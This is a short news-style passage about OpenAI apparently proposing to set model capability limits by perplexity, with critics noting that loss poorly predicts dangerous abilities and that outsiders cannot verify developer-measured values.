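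OpenAI wants to define the levels mainly by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing a language model's loss. Developers can forecast loss better than anything else about a model, so they would know early when a model was going to reach a limit. But loss is a poor guide to a model's dangerous abilities. Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculated its published values on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Alan Chan, of the research group GovAI, told reporters in September that developers can't be trusted completely to report on the safety of their own models. A limit that only the developer can measure wouldn't solve that problem.
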